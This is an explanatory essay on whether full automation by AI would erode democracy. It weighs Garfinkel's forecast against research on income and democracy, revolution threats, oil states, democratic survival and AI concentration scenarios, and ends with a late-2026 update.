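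Garfinkel returned to the comparison in a later handbook chapter, *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023), where he argues that AI is emerging as a general purpose technology, like electricity or the digital computer. Such technologies typically transform economies, armies and politics, but gradually and unevenly. If AI came to replace human labour in most domains, the closest historical parallels would be the Neolithic Revolution, in which people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. These two revolutions had opposite effects on political equality, so the parallel suggests a large change but doesn't show its direction.

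### What could spoil the argument

The economic argument requires full or nearly full automation, because partial automation has tended to raise wages. In a reply to a reader, Garfinkel imagines an economy that makes only bread and cheese, which people like to eat together. If machines take over cheese-making, demand for workers in the bread factories rises. If machines take over bread-making too, no jobs are left for the workers. People might still prefer human athletes, therapists or religious leaders, but those workers could not stop an automated army by going on strike.

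The argument also assumes that people still hold political power once machines do the work. If AI systems make the decisions, the question is very different. One reader doubted that humans would stay in control for any time after full automation, because AI development may be easier to automate than plumbing or nursing, so machines might surpass humans before they could replace every nurse. Garfinkel agreed that he should have emphasised this more. The reader added that even if humans did stay in control for a short time, democracy might survive that period because political systems change slowly.

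Another reader, who knew the research on how democracies break down, was more hopeful about inertia in general. Once a democracy is well established, people's norms and the role of the army change in ways that help keep it going. Garfinkel doubted that these changes could sustain democracy for centuries after the conditions that produced it had disappeared.

He also thinks full automation could help democracy, because machines could enforce the law and count votes correctly, which would make elections harder to tamper with. But they could protect a dictatorship just as well, so a lot would depend on who was in charge when the machines took over.

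The other way is through wealth. Garfinkel compares it to pie. If extra pie is worth much less to people who already have plenty, then the bigger the pie, the less they lose by eating half of it instead of the whole. This works only if the value of money falls quite fast as people get richer. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. Someone who loses half their wealth w then loses ln(w) − ln(w/2) = ln 2, or about 0.69 units of satisfaction, whether w is a million or a trillion, so getting richer doesn't make the loss any smaller.

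If the value of extra money falls faster than that, Garfinkel's point holds. If satisfaction is −1/w, for example, losing half its wealth lowers an elite's satisfaction by 1/w, so an elite that is ten times richer minds the loss a tenth as much. If the value falls more slowly, as when satisfaction is the square root of w, a richer elite minds the loss more.

Even if extra income quickly loses value as the elite gets richer, democracy may not survive, because the cost of repression also matters less. In the invented example, the automated elite loses 50 per cent of its income under democracy and 5 per cent if it represses. If satisfaction is −1/w, getting richer shrinks the loss of satisfaction from each in the same proportion, so repression remains the better deal. Wealth would help democracy more if repression also brought danger or guilt that money couldn't offset, or if voters wanted a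 fixed amount instead of a fixed share. If the elite's income grew tenfold while voters demanded the same amount, democracy would cost it 5 per cent of its income instead of 50.

### The forecast

Garfinkel's forecast is about the world a thousand years from now, and applies only if at least a million people still exist in some form and still largely govern themselves. He first gave about an 80 per cent chance that the share of people living under a proper democracy would be substantially lower than in 2021. The share in 2021 was between 10 and 50 per cent, depending on what counts as a proper democracy. He later lowered the chance to 65 per cent, partly because of some readers' comments, and described the figure as "mostly made-up".

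Garfinkel's estimate rests mainly on how rare democracy has been. If democracy's rise is mostly a cultural wave, he expects the wave to recede at some point in a thousand years. If the rise has economic causes, he thinks that, at best, future economic changes are about as likely to help democracy as to harm it. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely, and the chance of decline is 80 per cent under the cultural one and 50 per cent under the economic one. The overall chance is then 65 per cent. Garfinkel gives no such breakdown, but someone could reach his figure this way without believing that automation is especially bad for democracy. The reader's objection about foragers is therefore serious, because it challenges the historical comparison on which the forecast mostly depends.

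Garfinkel expected democracy to keep spreading for the next few decades. In the comments, he gave a 70 per cent chance that the average country would score higher in 2050 than in 2021 on Polity, a widely used rating of how democratic states are. Poorer countries were still developing, and he saw no sign that automation was already doing much to weaken democracy. He also thinks people read too much into recent events. In 1984, for example, the French writer Jean-François Revel suggested that democracy might prove "a brief parenthesis", and the Berlin Wall fell five years later. Garfinkel made an exception for very rapid progress in AI, a possibility that is harder to dismiss now than it was in 2021.

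## Does democracy depend on people being needed as workers and soldiers?

The economic argument that democracy will recede assumes that rulers share power because they need people to work and fight for them. If that is wrong, machines could take over both jobs without much harm to democracy. Nobody can test the assumption directly, because no country has automated its whole economy, but researchers have tested several related claims, with mixed results.

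### Does wealth make countries democratic?

Rich countries tend to be democracies. In the 1990s, a country twice as rich as another scored on average about 0.13 higher on a democracy index that runs from 0 to 1, according to figures in *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008). If wealth itself were the cause, automation that made countries much richer should be good for democracy.

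But something in a country's past may have made it both rich and democratic. The fact that the United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia doesn't show that Colombia becomes more democratic as it gets richer. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore compared each country with its own past. Between 1970 and 1995, a country whose income doubled relative to others' gained only about 0.02 more on the index, too little to distinguish from zero. They also found no link over the period from 1900 to 2000 in the 37 countries with long enough records. They found a link only over 500 years, when the countries that grew faster also became more democratic. They suspect that at certain turning points, such as European colonisation, some countries began to develop towards both prosperity and democracy and others towards neither.

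Other economists dispute the method. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the method was bound to make the effect of income look insignificant, and that a small change to it reveals a strong effect. *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* (Cervellati, Jung and colleagues, 2012) found significant effects that differed between former colonies and other countries.

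Neither result settles whether democracy depends on rulers needing their people, because a country can get richer without its rulers needing anyone more. But while the dispute lasts, it isn't safe to assume that economic growth from AI would protect democracy by itself.

### Revolts, strikes and the vote

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested whether European rulers extended the vote because they feared revolution. Fear is hard to measure, so they used revolutions in other countries as a proxy, since these could inspire rebels at home and alarm the government. Between 1820 and 1938, one more revolutionary event in Europe was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75 per cent higher odds of a major suffrage reform. Such an increase would raise a 4 per cent chance of reform in a given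 year to about 7 per cent.

A hidden factor might have made some countries both ready for reform and exposed to revolutions abroad. To explain away the link between revolutions abroad and reform, it would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the factors the study controlled for, which included income, education and war. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* adds that the link was stronger for countries close to the revolution in geography or language, and that a similar link appears in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007.

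Their model also helps to show how such a threat could disappear. In simplified form, people revolt when

q × p × G > μ

where q is how likely they think it is that the moment is right, p is the chance that a revolt succeeds if it is, G is what they would gain over their lifetimes, and μ is the cost of trying. Suppose that G is 100 and μ is 10. If p is one half, people revolt once they think the moment is more than 20 per cent likely to be right. If automated policing cut p to one in twenty, they would stay at home even if they were certain of the moment, because the expected gain would be only 5. The government would then have no revolt to buy off. (The numbers are invented, and Aidt and Jensen do not apply the model to machines.)

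Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed populations are not much more likely to be democracies. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat, since crowds and strikers can endanger a government without guns. He thinks mass armies mattered more. Leaders found it easier to raise these armies when they also extended political rights, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that war led to reform.

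Pressure from below explains fewer of the recent transitions. Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, examined every transition to democracy between 1980 and 2000 in two widely used datasets. They counted a transition as driven from below if poorer people, or organisations representing them, had threatened the rulers with demands for redistribution, and the rulers then seemed to give way because repression was becoming harder. They gave unclear cases the benefit of the doubt, and still only 55 to 58 per cent of transitions qualified. In the rest, foreign powers intervened, members of the elite fell out, or rulers expected to stay in control after elections.

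Fewer than a third of the returns to dictatorship came from conflict between the elite and the masses. More often the conflict cut across classes or divided the elite, particularly when part of the army staged a coup. These counts may understate the power of ordinary people, because a government that gives way before anyone mobilises usually isn't counted as having faced a threat.

The elite-competition theory of Ansell and Samuels fits some of the other cases. According to Haggard and Kaufman, Ansell and Samuels found in data going back to 1850 that concentrated landownership made democratisation less likely but rising income inequality made it more likely. A simple theory in which the rich resist democracy because they fear the poor would not predict the second result. Ansell and Samuels think rising inequality was a sign that new capitalists were challenging the landowners. On this account,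 democracy depends more on divisions within the elite than on a threat from workers.

Still, some protesters have been much more effective than others. In *Who Revolts*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) collected data on opposition movements worldwide from 1900 to 2006. They found a very robust link between movements dominated by industrial workers and later democracy, and mixed evidence for urban middle-class movements. According to their summary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), protests led by peasants rarely brought democratic reforms.

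Being needed doesn't by itself give people political power. Peasants grew the food, so agrarian rulers needed them at least as much as factory owners needed workers, yet few peasants ever got a vote. People gain power from being needed only if they can withhold what others need, and they usually have to do that together. A landlord can deal with scattered farmers one at a time and force each of them to work. Industrial workers were needed too, but they also worked side by side in cities, and many had unions. The data on protests can't separate the effect of being needed from the effect of being organised. If organisation mattered more, automation would still do harm by emptying the places where workers organised, but people might be able to organise elsewhere.

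### Rulers who can live off oil

Of existing economies, oil states come closest to one whose rulers don't need most of their people's work. The Gulf monarchies have become rich and stayed authoritarian. Von Knebel says this is partly because the owners of oil fields, like landowners, can't move their wealth abroad to escape a tax. He also cites research that democracies with oil-based economies are more likely to return to authoritarian rule. That fits the archaeological finding that premodern governments funded by mines and trade routes tended to be autocratic.

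Oil has not ended democracy everywhere. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one despite a large income from it. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their case doesn't show that a democracy could survive if nobody's work were needed.

The Gulf states also show that people without much leverage don't have to be poor. Von Knebel suggests that an automated autocracy might provide its people with basic services, and that such regimes could be the most stable autocracies because they would be popular. But if the government decided to stop providing those services, the people would have no way to make it continue.

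### How long can an established democracy last?

What keeps a democracy going may differ from what creates it. Aleman and Yang found that economic development is by far the best protection for an existing democracy, and that mass political conflict endangers new ones. Losing the power to revolt might therefore do less harm to an old democracy than to people still trying to get one.

In *Why Democracies Survive*, Brownlee and Miao (2022) studied 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019. They estimated how likely a typical democracy of the early twenty-first century is to survive for 20 years at different levels of income per person, excluding oil income. The last column of the table extends their estimates to 200 years, assuming the risk never changes.

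| Income per person | Chance of surviving 20 years | Chance of surviving 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | just over 33% | almost 0% |
| $5,000 | 60% | under 1% |
| $10,000 | 75% | 6% |
| $20,000 | 97% | 74% |

Even the richest democracy in the table would have only about a 22 per cent chance of going a thousand years without a breakdown, although it could recover from one. Rich democracies can therefore be safe for a generation even if Garfinkel is right to doubt that established habits could sustain them for centuries. His doubt is stronger if automation removes the conditions behind the estimates. Acemoglu and colleagues also report that their related work found no causal effect of income on transitions away from democracy, so wealth may only be a sign of whatever protects democracy.

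Brownlee and Miao think competition between parties helps protect democracy. A leader who wants to end that competition has to stay in power after losing voters' support, against rival parties and some of his own former supporters. Between 2000 and 2019, democracy weakened substantially but did not break down in 22 countries, more than two-thirds of those where it weakened. By contrast, Von Knebel cites a study in which only a fifth of democracies avoided breakdown once a decline had begun. Researchers disagree about how to measure such declines, which probably explains part of the difference.

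Turkey, where an elected president took over gradually, is the main exception among richer countries. According to Brownlee and Miao, a leader needs a large coalition of officials and ordinary supporters to do this without the army. Automated police and administrators would probably let him do it with a smaller one.

### What AI might take away

Von Knebel reviews research on why democracy arose and why it has lasted, and asks how automation would affect each cause. Much like Garfinkel, he traces democracy's rise to more equal incomes, mass armies and the demand for educated workers, and he thinks automation threatens all three. Automation could also start a vicious circle. As inequality grows, redistribution would cost the rich more, so they would fight harder to block it, which would make inequality worse.

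Von Knebel argues that democracies have lasted because they have been better at innovation, more successful in war, and better at using information than centrally planned states such as the Soviet Union. AI could do research for any regime, replace loyal soldiers, and let a central government process the information that overwhelmed Soviet planners. He considers the advantage in using information the most likely to vanish.

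His review has no new data, and he says researchers still disagree about whether democracies are more innovative. Democracies may therefore never have had that advantage to lose.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a worst case in which governments competing with other countries exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies then buy up energy suppliers, land and other businesses. Firms that have replaced their staff with AI can't easily go back, so the AI companies can raise prices or cut off anyone they dislike. They could in effect go on strike against a whole country. Governments would lose income tax just as more people needed welfare, and would have to bargain with the companies for money.

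A second danger, in Carvalho's view, is that factory owners could stop needing other people, even if no small group of companies dominates AI. Medieval lords were harsh, but they needed peasants, stewards and blacksmiths. Today a family that owns a car factory hires staff, sells cars and pays tax at several points along the way. If it switched the factory to making robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, it would need no workers and make no sales that a government could tax. Such families would have no material reason to pay for other people's schools, healthcare or basic income.

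This doesn't quite explain why everyone else would be helpless. If the owners withdrew into their own economy, other people could still work for one another, as they do now. They would be in serious trouble only if the owners also controlled the land, energy and minerals that everyone else needed. So the second danger depends more on concentrated ownership than Carvalho suggests.

The best-documented part of his scenario is that surveillance makes repression easier. He cites evidence from China, where local governments responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and the purchases helped to reduce it. However, this evidence comes from a country that was already a dictatorship.

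### Could anything replace labour as a source of power?

AI might become cheap enough for everyone. In Carvalho's more hopeful case, small organisations and even individuals run powerful systems on their own computers, so no company can threaten to cut them off. He thinks the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made this more likely. But profits and power could still go to whoever controls the most popular applications.

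He also proposes changes to law and government. Regulators would look at how much of the economy a person controls, as well as market share. One investor could, for example, use a chain of 51 per cent stakes to control companies worth $300 billion with a claim on only 30 per cent of their profits. Countries outside the United States would build their own AI systems. Some legislators would be chosen by lot, as Athens chose its councillors, which would make it harder for a narrow elite to select them. Carvalho admits that these legislators might be less expert, but expects expertise to matter less once AI can supply it.

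Another possibility is for most people to own shares in the machines, which would give them an income without a job and without depending on anyone's generosity. But shares, like votes and legal rights, are worth something only while somebody enforces them, whereas workers can go on strike even when the law forbids it.

That difference matters less as long as enforcing orders takes people. A president who wants to ignore a court or cancel an election needs officers and clerks who will go along with it, and they can refuse. Votes, rights and shares could therefore replace much of the power of labour if many people had to agree before machines could be used against citizens, but they would offer little protection if one person could give the order. Rivalry within the elite may help, since owners who distrust one another also want courts that none of them controls.

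### Boehm and the economists

Boehm and the economists agree that people stay free when they can make ruling them difficult or dangerous. But Boehm asks how the members of a band come to agree that a man has gone too far and that they will act, while the economists mostly ask what an elite will do once it faces a threat. Haggard and Kaufman call the economists' theories vague about how people manage to act together. Aidt and Jensen model everyone outside the elite as a single player, which leaves out the problem of coordination that Boehm's bands solve through gossip and shared values.

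The two accounts therefore complement each other. Peasants had something to withhold but could rarely act together, while workers without jobs might have nothing to withhold even if they did act together. The abilities to work, fight, coordinate and leave each matter in at least one account. What follows is inference, except for the points credited to von Knebel and Carvalho.

Full automation would remove the ability to work more completely than any other ability. Until then, AI could strengthen that ability for some people, because a person who can run a business with AI depends less on an employer. A strike by the last few indispensable workers could also be very effective, but a small group with that much power might use it only for its own benefit.

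Autonomous weapons could strengthen or weaken people's power against their government, depending on who has them. Von Knebel notes that they may spread to groups outside government within two decades, which would make repression riskier. Their spread would put people in something like the position of foragers, among whom anyone can kill the strongest man in camp, but in a society of millions of strangers it would also arm terrorists and gangs. If governments keep the best weapons, they would no longer need conscripts or depend on soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd, and people would lose both of these checks on their government.

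Boehm adds most on the question of coordination. Surveillance can keep people from coordinating by making it dangerous to say what they think, and Carvalho fears that AI-made virtual worlds will distract people from politics altogether. But AI could also translate between groups, search public records for abuses and help strangers organise. Whether it helps the many more than the ruler probably depends on who can read people's messages.

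Leaving protects the person who goes and deprives the leader of a hunter or a taxpayer. Once a state no longer needs people's work, it loses little when they leave, and other countries have less reason to take them in. In Carvalho's scenario, the elite leaves everyone else instead.

### Where things stand in late 2026

AI has come much closer to doing people's jobs. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

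The effect on employment is much smaller so far. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

Forecasts for human-level AI have shortened. Garfinkel's 2021 essay cited a survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to be able to do everything people can within about 150 years. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Employers and armies would still need time to adopt such systems. But if the forecast is even roughly right, people living in democracies today may find out whether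 the economic theory is true.

None of this yet shows that automation causes democracy to decline. By one count that von Knebel cites, 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, when AI agents could still do very little paid work. Those countries' rulers still needed workers and soldiers, so something else was weakening democracy there.
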